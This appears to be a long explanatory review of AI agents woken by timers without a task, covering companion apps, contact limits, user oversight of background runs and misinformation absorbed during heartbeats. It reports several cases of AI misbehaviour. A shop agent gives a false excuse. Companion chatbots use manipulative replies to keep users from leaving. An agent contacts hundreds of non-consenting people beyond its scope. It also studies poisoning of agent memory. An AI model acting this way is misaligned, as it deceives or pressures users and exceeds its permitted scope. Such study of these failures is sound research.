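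Another prompt, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing," is close to a heartbeat prompt. It made little difference for the nine models that the researchers could run exactly as before. They mentioned at least one piece of unfinished business in 59% of runs but worked on one in only 3.1%. The models might be better assistants than these results suggest, because they had no way to message anyone in the experiment. An agent that noticed the overdue review and told the user about it would have done its job, but the researchers counted a run that only mentioned the review as idle.

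With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on the unfinished business in 87% of its runs, far more than any other model, and left a file that contradicted the records in 35%. When an assistant tidies its user's notes at night, such an error could do more harm than idleness, because the assistant would rely on the wrong figure in later runs.

Both this study and Szeider's tested Claude Sonnet 4 with a prompt that included the words "do what you want". In Szeider's trials, it experimented on itself and built a vocabulary for inner experience. In this study's city budgeting office, it left an accurate file about the office in 10 of 15 runs. The comparison is loose because the rest of the prompt and the tools also differed, but it suggests that what the model finds in its environment largely determines what it works on when it is free to choose.

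Small changes in wording also matter. Kozachek and Srivastava reworded the open prompts for two of the models without changing their meaning. In the college scenario, Qwen2.5 7B wrote that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original "Do what you want," 0% with one rewording and 100% with another. Llama produced something in 30% to 100% of runs, depending on the office and wording. The type of output varied less, with Llama always producing filler files and Qwen never doing so.

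Training also changes this behaviour. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents had up to 100 steps in a simulated environment and no task. The researchers measured what share of its important places, objects and states each agent discovered. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% on average, but only 18.8% after reinforcement learning on assigned tasks. Training a model to complete users' requests may therefore also affect what it does when it has no task.

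### Weeks of running without a task

Experiments of ten cycles or 50 turns are short compared with the months an assistant may spend waking on a schedule. In some longer demonstrations, "no task" means only that the user gave none. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session that began when the system detected that the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. The agent chose its work from patrol and self-improvement routines that the developers had built in, and their policy limited it to inspection, reports, new tools and reversible maintenance.

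*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that were built on OpenClaw, connected to the internet and run for about twelve weeks in the spring of 2026. The agents used four different models and had money to spend on model calls. Heartbeats woke them, at first every five minutes, which was too often. Dozens of overnight wake-ups cost a few cents each, and one agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep.

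At first the agents did little except answer people and one another. In late April, the researchers deleted two default OpenClaw instructions, one that began "You have no independent goals" and one that encouraged silence when idle. They also replaced the description of the agent as a personal assistant with one of artificial life in the real world. In the transcripts that the models read, they changed the labels "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other". Spontaneous messages then rose steeply.

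Over the twelve weeks, one agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Another wrote essays and published them as a book, which a stranger bought for $5. Nobody had assigned this work, but outside messages prompted some of what the agents did. The essay writer also built a game, largely because a forum commenter asked for one. A third agent accepted a software access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender.

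Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the new description from the agents' own development. They made other changes during the same weeks, and the agents could find out online that they were part of an artificial life project. The measure of spontaneity is also generous. It counts any message that follows at least 15 minutes of silence, so a reply that arrived after 20 minutes would count as spontaneous. The clearest result is that editing a few sentences may be enough to make a quiet OpenClaw agent busy.

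Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month that year. The prompt, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told the model that its task was to generate profits. The shop is therefore evidence of how a model drifts during a long assignment, and only indirect evidence of what it does without one.

The agent did drift, at one point telling an employee that it was waiting by the vending machine in a navy blue blazer and a red tie. According to VentureBeat, it later explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, which it was not. In the second phase, Anthropic added another AI agent as chief executive. The Decoder reports that the two agents spent nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". They could do this without customers because each message gave the other agent something to answer.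 In Szeider's cycles, the model similarly read its own last output. In both set-ups, much of what a model reads is text that a model has just written, so a subject that comes up once can easily dominate what follows.

### What programs save from a quiet afternoon

In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) compared how developers set up agents for the time between conversations. They read the code, prompts and documentation of twelve open-source projects but did not run any of them. Four were companions, which their developers present as a friend, partner or character. Four were assistants, including OpenClaw, one was both, and three were components such as memory stores. The researchers chose the twelve from 93 eligible projects to contrast with one another, so the sample shows what developers have built but not how common each design is.

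Companions and assistants use the same machinery, including heartbeats and stored memory, but they tend to save different things:

| Program | Type | What background runs save | Do later runs use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| pulse | Companion | An episode about the interval | Yes |
| Psycheros (optional mode) | Companion | First-person notes on the passing of time | Yes |
| dylan-heartbeat | Companion add-on | Diary entries, if the model writes any | The researchers found no code for this |
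| Sentient | Assistant | Corrected facts about the user, without duplicates | Yes |
| OpenClaw (optional job) | Assistant | Recently used memories, moved to long-term storage | They are available for later use |

Suppose the user doesn't open the app all afternoon. At a heartbeat, pulse's prompt gives the model four options: exploring, creating something, contacting the user or resting. Even if the model rests, the program saves an episode with a short note for continuity, and later heartbeats include that note in the prompt. If the user asks that evening what the model has been doing, it may well have an answer. Sentient can use the same afternoon to merge duplicate facts and resolve contradictions in what it has stored about the user.

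The assistant Leon writes a first-person account of what it has learned about serving its user. The companion program N.E.K.O mainly processes records of conversations and does not describe the time between them.

Programs can also prompt the model to develop. In pulse, the agent keeps separate journal entries about itself, the user and their relationship. If an entry is unchanged for 30 days, the program prompts the model to revise it, and after 90 days the prompt puts more emphasis on growth. A user who reads that her companion has changed over the past few months might mistake the result of a timed prompt for inner development.

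### Why people who set the timer still credit the agent

Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own AI companions. Seven reported that a timer or scheduler woke the model. One participant, P10, had once mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. After a scheduled wake-up, her companion looked up the school's website without being asked, and she was moved that it had paid attention. The interviewer asked whether it mattered that a program had triggered this. She replied that it did not, because only the waking was programmed, and "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment."

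Others also held two such views at once. P1 knew that AI has no consciousness, yet her companion felt to her more like a being with a soul. P2 wanted an AI partner with an independent personality, "even though that personality may be simulated". Feng and colleagues conclude that people perceive autonomy where the configuration leaves the model a choice. The model has no such choice about a reminder the user requested for four o'clock, but it decides almost everything in an open-ended wake-up.

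This impression affected what people built. P9 gave her companion a file for wishes that it might never be able to fulfil. P10 worked hard to connect an email tool so that her companion could write to pen pals without her reading the letters, though it used the tool only a few times. P3 deleted much of her system prompt after her companion called it too controlling. What a model writes about itself can therefore lead the user to loosen its instructions. Participants also set firm limits, sometimes after something went wrong. P1 restricted her companion to read-only access after it altered files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection.

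The sample is narrow. All ten participants were women aged 19 to 37 whom the researchers found through one social media platform, and nine described the AI as a romantic partner. The researchers looked for people in sustained relationships with their companions, which leaves out anyone who built one, found it hollow and deleted it. They did not check the participants' accounts of how their systems worked. The distinction between the wake-up and the choice comes from one participant, P10, and a user whose assistant only watches her inbox may never see it that way. But the interviews do show that someone can understand the mechanism and still have the impression that the AI is making a choice.

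### Whether idle activity shows what a model prefers

If Opus philosophises whenever it has no task and GPT-5 builds things, each model might be showing a preference, just as how people spend a free afternoon partly reflects what they like. This inference has some support because the models differ despite having the same prompt and tools, and no user asked for either activity.

The timer, the prompt and the stored notes explain a great deal of the output, and the objection is that they explain all of it. The timer starts each run, and pulse's prompt lists the options. Claude Sonnet 4 turned from its inner life to a city budget when it had one to read. In OpenLife, the agents' self-directed output grew more distinct over the first weeks. Two agents on the same model can become more different only through what they store and read, because their runs don't change the model.

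The remaining explanation is a disposition, a tendency to respond to certain text in a certain way. GPT-5 and Opus responded differently to Szeider's prompt, most likely because of their training. Calling this disposition a preference implies that the model would also choose the activity over available alternatives when the prompt was worded differently or the setting changed, and perhaps even if it had to give something up. None of these studies tested that. Szeider attributes the patterns to training on human text and makes no claim about self-awareness, and Kozachek and Srivastava make no claim about intent or preference.

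Asking the model is not a good substitute, because in Szeider's experiment the answer depended heavily on which transcript the model read. After the tenth cycle of each trial, Szeider had each of the six models read the trial's history as though it were its own and rate its own level of experience from 1 to 10. Grok's ratings averaged 1.0 on its own trials and 9.3 on Claude Sonnet 4's.

The same swap would make a good experiment if the new model simply carried on. If GPT-5 received Opus's notes and kept philosophising, the notes would be driving the activity. If it soon went back to building things, the model would be. A proper comparison would need several other controls:

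- many runs for each combination of model, prompt and notes;
- several wordings of each prompt, including some that offer silence as an equally easy choice;
- a set of possible activities in random order, some of which use up a limited budget;
- raters who do not know which model produced the output.

P10's case could be tested in the same way. A researcher could replay the wake-up a hundred times with the remark about the school in the notes, a hundred times with a remark about a missed holiday, and a hundred times with neither. If the agent looked up whichever regret it found, the subject would have come from the notes, and the general habit of following up on regrets would have come from the model. That result would not show that P10's companion cared about the school, though she might reasonably still value the habit.

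Such tests can be inexpensive. Kozachek and Srivastava paid about $120 for their 2,400 main runs, or five cents each, though frontier models and longer histories would cost more. A disposition would be worth measuring even if it turned out not to be a preference, because it would help a developer predict what an assistant will do at the many wake-ups when nothing is due.

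## Reasons for making contact, quiet hours and refusals

An assistant with nothing to report can still send a message if its developer has given it some other reason to write. Three reasons are common, and the same heartbeat can serve any of them:

- A task needs the user: "Your landlord wants the signed form by five."
- The developer treats the relationship as reason enough: "It's been quiet today. I was thinking of you."
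- A business wants the user back: "You still haven't used your new credit line."

In the twelve open-source projects that Feng and colleagues compared, assistants generally contacted the user only when they had something useful to say. Before Sentient sends a suggestion, a model considers whether the moment is right, what matters most to the user, and which suggestions she has already received. GAIA acts without being asked only on explicit reminders and tracked tasks. If the user merely mentions that she ought to renew her passport, GAIA's prompt instructs the model to remember this but not to treat it as a task.

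Companions could also message the user without a task. N.E.K.O invites the user to play mini-games. Miru, a companion app with an on-screen character, may send a light greeting when the user has been quiet for a long time or has not answered its last message. Its prompt describes silence as a possible sign of restraint and a long absence as a possible sign of coldness. A user who spent the day in meetings may therefore get a message based on a guess about her feelings.

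An unwanted reminder is easier to dismiss than a message like "I was thinking of you" because a reminder can be wrong. If the user sent the form yesterday, she can tell the assistant that its reminder was a false alarm. "I was thinking of you" makes no claim about her affairs that she could correct. The expected-value rule is also hard to apply to such a message, since there is no need whose probability the model could estimate. Feng and colleagues argue that turning down such a message may feel like rebuffing the agent, whereas turning down a reminder is more like switching off a feature. They infer this from the designs and did not test it on users.

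An experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) gives some support to the argument that people find it hard to ignore a chatbot's message. People chatted with a chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye, and in most conditions the chatbot objected. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the person then wrote back, and 42.8% of these people replied politely, including one who wrote "You take care of yourself too". About half of the users of Replika, a popular companion app, have a romantic relationship with their companion, according to an earlier De Freitas study cited in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). These users presumably find it even harder to ignore a message.

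One message can have several reasons behind it. A prompt to finish signing up, for example, may help both the customer and the company. Asking what the sender would count as failure often makes the reasons easier to tell apart. A reminder fails if the user misses the deadline anyway, while a message meant to bring the user back to the app fails if they get what they need from the notification and don't open the app.

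### Quiet hours in code and in prompts

If a user doesn't want messages after ten at night, the developer can set an enforced limit in code, which holds messages back, or an instructed limit in the prompt, which the model could fail to follow.

In Sentient, Miru and N.E.K.O, the model can propose a message, but the program's code can delay or block it. Sentient's code holds a notification written during quiet hours, for example at 23:00, until those hours end. Miru's code checks whether the user has recently been active before it delivers a greeting, and N.E.K.O's code pauses contact after the user says goodbye.

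GAIA sometimes starts a background run by mistake, for instance for a task that no longer matters. The prompt tells the model to stop without notifying the user, but Feng and colleagues found no code that would block a notification if the model wrote one anyway.

The dylan-heartbeat add-on, which wakes a companion after a period of silence, sends messages by default. The model has to output the marker NO_ACTION to stay silent, and the program normally pushes any other text to the user's phone without review. If the model writes "She's probably asleep, I'll leave her alone" but omits the marker, the user normally receives that sentence as a message. OpenClaw handles plain text replies in much the same way, and avoiding this problem is one advantage of its separate notification tool.

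The user would see the same thing in all these cases, a message at an hour when she didn't want one, but the fault lies in different places. With Sentient, the developer's checks missed a situation. With GAIA, the model ignored its prompt. With dylan-heartbeat, the program may have worked exactly as its developer intended. A quiet week doesn't tell her which arrangement she has either, because a model that has followed its prompt for seven nights looks just like a program that blocks messages. (Because Feng and colleagues did not run the code, they can say where each limit sits but not how often the instructed ones fail.)

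Without an enforced limit, an agent can contact many people it should not. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent sent updates to people in a small firm's database. In the largest run without controls, it contacted 220 people, of whom only 14 were within the scope of the task and 131 had not given consent. In each of the three largest such runs, the firm had no lawful basis for contacting 94% to 96% of the recipients. These runs had the most recipients, so a typical run may have gone better.

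In other runs, a permission control allowed the agent to search only for current professional clients who had agreed to marketing. The agent told the manager that it couldn't browse the other names. Instructions that specified the agent's purpose also had some effect. With a specified purpose, the researchers recorded 108 refusals, some of them to a manager who pointed out that the database held hundreds of people. But instructions work only if the agent refuses every time the manager asks, whereas the permission control prevents it from contacting anyone outside the permitted group.

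Code can enforce limits based on the time or the number of messages, but it can't judge how important a message is. Quiet hours would hold back a flood warning as well as a greeting. A developer can exempt messages that the model marks as urgent, but the limit then depends on how well the model judges urgency. It would be safer to let the user name the exceptions, such as alerts about messages from her mother's care home, and have the code check the sender.

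### What "maybe later" becomes

A refusal is harder to enforce than quiet hours because someone or something first has to decide what the user meant. If the assistant makes an offer and the user replies "maybe later", four of the programs Feng and colleagues examined would handle this reply in quite different ways, assuming each treats it as a refusal.

| Program | What the refusal changes | What applies the change | How long it lasts |
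|---|---|---|---|
| N.E.K.O (companion) | The next mini-game invitation waits longer | Code | Until the waiting time runs out |
| Leon (assistant) | Similar suggestions come less often and further apart | Code, after a model has classified the reply | A lasting rule |
| GAIA (assistant) | The model should not repeat the offer | The model, if it follows its prompt | As long as the model complies |
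| Miru (companion) | A record of the relationship includes her response | The model, when it reads the record | Until the record changes |

N.E.K.O's response to a refusal is the easiest to predict, but the longer wait applies only to invitations to mini-games. A user who turns down a game could still get some other message from the companion soon afterwards.

Leon's rule is broader and code enforces it, but whether it takes effect depends on how a model classifies the user's reply. If the model classifies "maybe later" as a firm no, the user may get far fewer suggestions about something they wanted to come back to. If it classifies the reply as a yes or as no answer, the suggestions continue at the same rate.

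In GAIA, the model can respect a user's refusal only if the run includes some record of it. If a later run includes neither the exchange nor a memory of it, the model could repeat the offer while following its prompt perfectly.

Miru records the refusal as part of a description of how the user responds to being approached. The model might write, for example, that she tends to put things off when she is tired, and this note could affect the tone and timing of messages for months. Feng and colleagues found no code that shows her the note, so she can't correct it and may not know it exists.

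A user who says "maybe later" is postponing, so the obvious response is to ask again later. N.E.K.O comes closest to this because it can invite the user again after the longer wait, but its configuration sets the length of that wait. A friend would probably wait a few days, see whether the moment looked better, and drop the subject after a second "maybe later". The "Reconsider" entries in Yang's message queue would suit this approach well because they schedule another look rather than a message.

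A refusal may also apply only to certain topics. Someone who doesn't want to play a game may still want to hear about her landlord. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) is a benchmark of how well personal agents remember their users' preferences about interaction. One of its 14 attributes is willingness to be contacted, which is set to either Low or High. When something relevant happens and no request is active, an agent should message a High user but not a Low user. Having only two settings makes the right answer easy to check, which a benchmark needs, but neither setting would fit a user who wants messages about every deadline and no greetings.

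Feng and colleagues recommend that developers store refusals as configured rules instead of prompt instructions, and that programs send nothing unless the model explicitly decides to. A useful rule would record what the user refused and when the refusal ends, in a place where she can read and change it. A model could still draft the rule from her words, and the assistant could show her the draft, such as "No game invitations until Friday", so that she could quickly correct a misreading.

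### How companion apps reply to a goodbye

Developers who earn money from the time people spend in an app have a reason to let a user's refusal have little effect. The best evidence on this concerns how apps respond when a user tries to leave, which De Freitas and colleagues tested on six companion apps in 2025. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot and then sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two of them judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

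PolyBuzz's replies were manipulative 59.0% of the time, Talkie's 57.0%, Replika's 31.0%, Character.ai's 26.5% and Chai's 13.5%. The average for these five is 37.4%, the paper's headline figure. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, and including it lowers the average to 31%. Flourish is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, which fits the idea that commercial incentives matter. But it is only one app, and it also differs from the others in subject.

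The apps produced these replies after only a very short conversation. The audit doesn't show that anyone at these companies wrote instructions to make people stay. Users create many of the characters on some of these platforms, and a model imitating a needy lover from fiction might object to a goodbye without being instructed to. A company that measures how long people stay could still notice the effect and choose not to change it.

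De Freitas and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant got one of six replies at random and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read the same kind of exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale from 0 to 100.

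| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (separate study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60.2 |
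| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70.0 |

The paper reports that these tactics raise engagement up to 14 times, partly because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost nothing. The most effective reply kept people for about another minute and a half. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Three-quarters of those who wrote back repeated that they were leaving.

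The "one more thing" reply is the most worrying of the five. It held people longest, and although readers in the other study rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, it didn't make them any more likely to say they would quit. A company that tracked only usage and cancellations would see a benefit and no harm. The reply also works on people new to the chatbot. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, its effect was the same after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

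An assistant that messages first could use the same trick by sending a notification that says only "There's something I want to tell you". These experiments don't show how well that would work, because the participants were in a paid study and already had the chat open, whereas a notification has to draw someone away from whatever else they are doing. But a teaser in a notification is easy to recognise, because the assistant could have put the news in the same space.

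### Chatbots and sales agents that write first

Meta has tested unrequested chatbot messages with the stated aim of bringing users back. In July 2025, Business Insider reported on leaked guidelines from Alignerr, a data-labelling firm helping Meta train custom chatbots to send follow-ups on Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the documents described the project, known as Omni, as a way to "provide value for users". SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) gives the project's aims as re-engagement and retention. Meta confirmed to TechCrunch that it was testing follow-ups.

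BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged* reproduces a sample message in which a character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" offers recommendations for the user's next film night. No task requires the user's attention, and nothing has changed since the user last wrote.

The Decoder reports that a chatbot in the project could message a user only if the user had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and could then send only one follow-up. If code counts the messages, these limits are enforced and much stricter than anything in dylan-heartbeat. They protect people who tried a chatbot once and lost interest. But the threshold also directs follow-ups to those who already chat the most, who may include people trying to cut down. And since the limit applies to each chatbot, someone who talks to six of them could get six messages.

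The Sydney company Lorikeet sells businesses an agent called Dreamweaver, which contacts their customers by phone, text message and email. The business chooses a goal, such as keeping customers or raising what each one spends. The agent runs regular check-ins and also reacts to changes such as falling usage. Each time, it can message the customer, give a task to a human colleague, or wait. A heartbeat assistant makes a similar choice, but with Dreamweaver the business sets the goal and its customer receives the message.

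The business website Under30CEO repeats Lorikeet's claim that at PayJoy, which lends to people with little access to credit, 30% more new customers used their credit line in the first two weeks. This is a vendor's figure from one pilot, given without the number of customers. Lorikeet also claims to check every message against permitted hours, a frequency cap and the customer's consent, and to keep a group of customers who get no messages so that the business can measure the effect.

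At PayJoy, though, such a comparison would measure only whether messages make people borrow sooner. A borrower who needed the money and may be glad of the nudge counts towards the 30% just as much as one who could have managed without it and may end up with avoidable debt. To find out whether outreach serves its customers, PayJoy would have to compare an outcome that matters to them, such as missed repayments six months later.

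### When an unrequested message helps

An assistant may also have good reason to message someone when there is no task. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which conversations with an AI companion relieved loneliness. But a reactive assistant helps only people who write to it, and someone who is isolated or depressed may be the least likely to start a conversation. P10 had never asked her companion to look up the school she regretted not attending, but she was moved when it did.

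A well-known trial of human contact suggests that a message might help someone even if it has no practical purpose. In San Francisco, the psychiatrist Jerome Motto and the statistician Alan Bostrom followed 843 people who had been in hospital with depression or suicidal thoughts and had then refused or dropped out of further treatment. Half of them, chosen at random, received short letters that expressed concern and asked for nothing, at least four times a year for five years. Motto and Bostrom reported in 2001 that this group had a significantly lower suicide rate over the first two years. Later trials of similar contact have had mixed results.

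The letters came from a person who had met the patient in hospital, so the trial can't show that a program's letters would help anyone. But it counts against a rule that an assistant may write only when a task requires the user's involvement. It also shows why the scope of a refusal matters. These patients had refused treatment, and a system that recorded this as refusing all contact would have stopped the letters.

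The letters differ from the companion apps' replies in three ways that a developer could copy: they came about once a season, they contained everything the sender had to say, and the recipient lost nothing by not answering. A check-in that the user requested, at an hour she chose, is even easier to defend. If she asks an assistant to check on her every evening after an operation, the greeting is a scheduled task, and she can judge it by whether it arrives.

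### What developers' rules cover

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Among its firmest commitments is that OpenAI will not allow its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. A section added in October 2025, "Respect real-world ties", discourages language that could contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance on the assistant, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can't override that section. It would plainly discourage "Please don't leave, I need you!", but it is less clear whether it would discourage "I was thinking of you".

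In March 2026, OpenAI also adjusted GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…". The change concerns chat replies, but teasers resemble the "one more thing" line that kept people longest in the Harvard experiment. An earlier addition to the Model Spec requires an agent to stay within a scope that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, and to favour minimal disruption. A user who switches on a heartbeat has presumably agreed to some messages, but how many and about what depends on the product's settings.

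Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly states that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about someone is, and should not try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake. This would rule out a message whose only purpose is to bring someone back. Like the Model Spec, though, the constitution guides a model's judgment and leaves quiet hours and message caps to the product. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, so a user can rely on these rules about as much as on an instruction in a prompt.

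The Model Spec's ranking of instructions can also cause a heartbeat to override a user's refusal. Developers' instructions outrank users', and when two instructions of equal rank conflict, the later one applies. OpenClaw sends its heartbeat prompt as a user message, so the prompt has the same rank as what the user writes. Suppose the user writes "no check-ins this week" on Monday, and Tuesday's heartbeat brings up a checklist with the item "send a light check-in". Under a literal reading, the checklist item applies because it came later. Under the Model Spec, the model should also consider what the instructions were meant to achieve, so a capable model would probably stay silent. But it would be more reliable to have code remove the item from the checklist until the following Monday.

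### What the law covers

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, sets disclosure and safety requirements for companion chatbots. It exempts chatbots that a business uses only for customer service. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is not human wherever a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours in a continuing conversation, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. The law doesn't limit how often a companion chatbot may start a conversation, or require it to stop when the user declines.

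Feng and colleagues object that disclosure doesn't address what matters for people like their participants, who had built their companions themselves and knew they were talking to an AI. The researchers would prefer rules on what an agent retains, when it may make contact, and whether it must respect a refusal.

The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025 and sent orders to seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.ai. It asked how they make money from engagement and how they measure harm to children and teenagers. The inquiry can lead to a report or later enforcement, but it does not require companies to send fewer messages.

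China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, go further in one respect, at least in the internet regulator's draft of December 2025. The draft required companion services to provide an easy way to leave and forbade them to obstruct users who wanted to go. It also required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. Under these terms, answering a user's goodbye with "No, you're not going" would be hard to defend. However, the provisions on leaving deal with the end of a conversation, so they don't appear to cover a greeting that starts a new one the next morning.

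Older rules on advertising are stricter about refusals. US law requires companies that send marketing emails to let recipients opt out and to stop within ten business days of a request. The law covers Dreamweaver's emails if they advertise something. A companion's "thinking of you" message arrives as a notification and advertises nothing, so the law does not require its developer to keep honoring a refusal.

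## Monitoring work the user does not see

A user who asks a chatbot a question knows that a run took place, what she asked for and what came back. She may not know every page the model read, but she can judge the answer while she still remembers the question. With a heartbeat, she may know none of this, because a timer starts the run, the prompt comes from a developer or from a checklist she wrote months ago, and she receives nothing if the model outputs the silence marker.

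An assistant that wakes every half hour, day and night, runs 336 times a week. A user who gets ten messages that week has seen the result of at most ten runs, about 3%. The model may have read her email, opened web pages or saved notes in any of the other 326. An hourly schedule produces 168 runs a week, and a half-hourly one that stops at night produces 182, so ten messages would cover only 5% to 6% of runs.

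She can't be sure how many times the agent ran either. The program skips a heartbeat when the agent is busy or the checklist is empty, and events such as a finished command trigger extra runs. A week with two messages could contain hundreds of runs or a handful.

Spot checks are unlikely to catch a single bad run. If one of a week's 336 runs went wrong and the user read 20 records chosen at random, she would have about a 6% chance (20/336) of finding it. For an even chance, she would have to read 168 records, which would take nearly three hours a week at a minute each.

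### What OpenClaw hides and what it keeps

OpenClaw hides quiet heartbeats from its chat history but can keep them in its stored transcript, partly for auditing, according to its documentation. As of October 2026, the transcript also marks whether the timer, a finished command or some other event started a turn. When the program starts a turn with no user text, OpenClaw can mark the input as hidden from the chat window while keeping it in the history that the model reads.

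A second record, the ledger described in OpenClaw's *Audit history*, covers all of the agent's activity. By default, it lists which agent ran, when, how the run ended and which tools it used. It leaves out prompts, message texts, web addresses and everything the tools received or returned. If a heartbeat at 03:00 opened a web page and saved a note, the ledger would show a completed run with two tool actions. The user would need the transcript to find out which page it opened and what the note says.

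The ledger keeps up to 30 days of records and 100,000 rows. Each run and each tool action adds one row when it starts and another when it finishes, so an agent that runs every half hour and averages more than about 33 tool actions per run would fill the ledger in less than 30 days. Message records and a fuller record of who or what started each run are both off by default. A crash or a full queue can also cause entries to be lost. The developers warn that "Absence of a row proves nothing", so a night with no rows is weak evidence that the agent did nothing.

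### Who reads the records

A record helps with oversight only if someone looks at it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, argue that ordinary users may never review these transcripts. They did not measure this, but it is plausible, because reading OpenClaw's ledger takes a typed command, and someone who talks to her assistant through WhatsApp has little reason to open a terminal. Some users also don't want to read everything. P10, for example, wanted her companion to have private pen pals.

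Some people read the logs when something puzzles them. augmentedthinker's *Isolated Sessions, Model Quotas, and Auditability* (2026) describes how one OpenClaw user tried to explain several confusing behaviours, including heartbeat messages that had arrived on Telegram but that the user could not find in the main transcript. The note comes from a single, technically skilled user, but it suggests that noticing something odd can lead someone to check the logs. A run that goes wrong silently gives the user nothing odd to notice.

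Companies whose products have an activity page could fairly easily count how many users open it in an ordinary week, and how many do so only after an unexpected message. If most visits follow a message, the page helps explain what users have already noticed but does little to reveal what they haven't.

### Misinformation read in the background

Suppose that during the three o'clock heartbeat, the model checks the inbox and reads a newsletter that wrongly claims a savings account is fully insured. Nothing is urgent, so the model doesn't message the user. On Friday she asks where to put her savings, and the model recommends that account. She never opened the newsletter and doesn't know it influenced the answer.

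Zhang and colleagues tested whether this can happen. By default the heartbeat shares the user's session, so a false claim the model reads at night can still be in its input in the morning. If the model saves the claim to a memory file, the claim can outlast the session. The model only has to treat the claim as true for this to work, so no one has to hack the assistant or hide commands in the text.

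The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, a discussion site whose users are mostly AI agents, to avoid exposing other people's agents to false claims. They set up five OpenClaw agents with different personalities, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. During a heartbeat, each agent read a misleading post about software versions, financial products or academic papers. Its user then asked it a related question, and another copy of Haiku judged whether the agent gave the bad advice without mentioning the risk.

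The paper's headline rate of 61% is for the most easily misled agent under the most persuasive conditions, when the question came immediately in the same session. The average across all five agents under those conditions was about 47%. Agents believed a claim most often when other accounts seemed to agree with it, and much less often when someone expressed doubt. The poster's standing mattered less.

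The agent configured with a bold personality gave bad advice in 61.1% of cases, and the one with a sceptical personality did so in 16.7%. A few sentences in a configuration file can therefore reduce the problem considerably, but nothing enforces those instructions, and they did not eliminate the bad advice. A very suspicious assistant might also doubt a genuine email from the user's landlord.

Giving the agents web search for the user's question hardly helped, lowering the average from about 47% to 44%. Sometimes an agent didn't search, or searched and still trusted the post. On financial questions, the bold agent's rate rose from 66.7% to 91.7%, but each figure seems to come from just 12 trials.

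### From one session to the next

In a second study, the researchers tested whether a false claim could reach long-term memory. After the heartbeat, the agent did ordinary tasks. In most trials, its user then asked it to save what it had learned. The researchers started a fresh session and asked the related question. A third study repeated this with the misleading post among 19 harmless ones in a growing feed.

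| What the user asked the agent to save | One post: claim saved | One post: bad advice later | Feed: claim saved | Feed: bad advice later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anything interesting | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| What it had learned that day | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Everything important | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Useful findings, after reviewing the whole session | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

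(The agents behind these figures had no web search when they answered. With it, the highest rates of bad advice fell to 42.2% for the single post and 11.1% for the feed.)

In the top row of the table, where the user didn't ask the agent to save anything, no agent saved the claim and none gave bad advice in the new session. This row also serves as a control, since it indicates that the agents didn't give the bad advice without the saved claim. The claim lasted only when the user, unaware of what the agent had read, made an innocent request such as "save what you've learned today". Depending on its settings, OpenClaw can also save material by itself before it compresses a long conversation, so it might save the claim unasked in a session that lasts for weeks.

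The figures for the feed come from conditions closer to normal use. Even after the strongest request to save, about one answer in six was bad, compared with three in four when the heartbeat led straight to the misleading post. The averages appear to come from 45 trials each, so small differences mean little. The small number of trials probably explains why agents saved the claim less often when asked to save everything important than when asked what they had learned.

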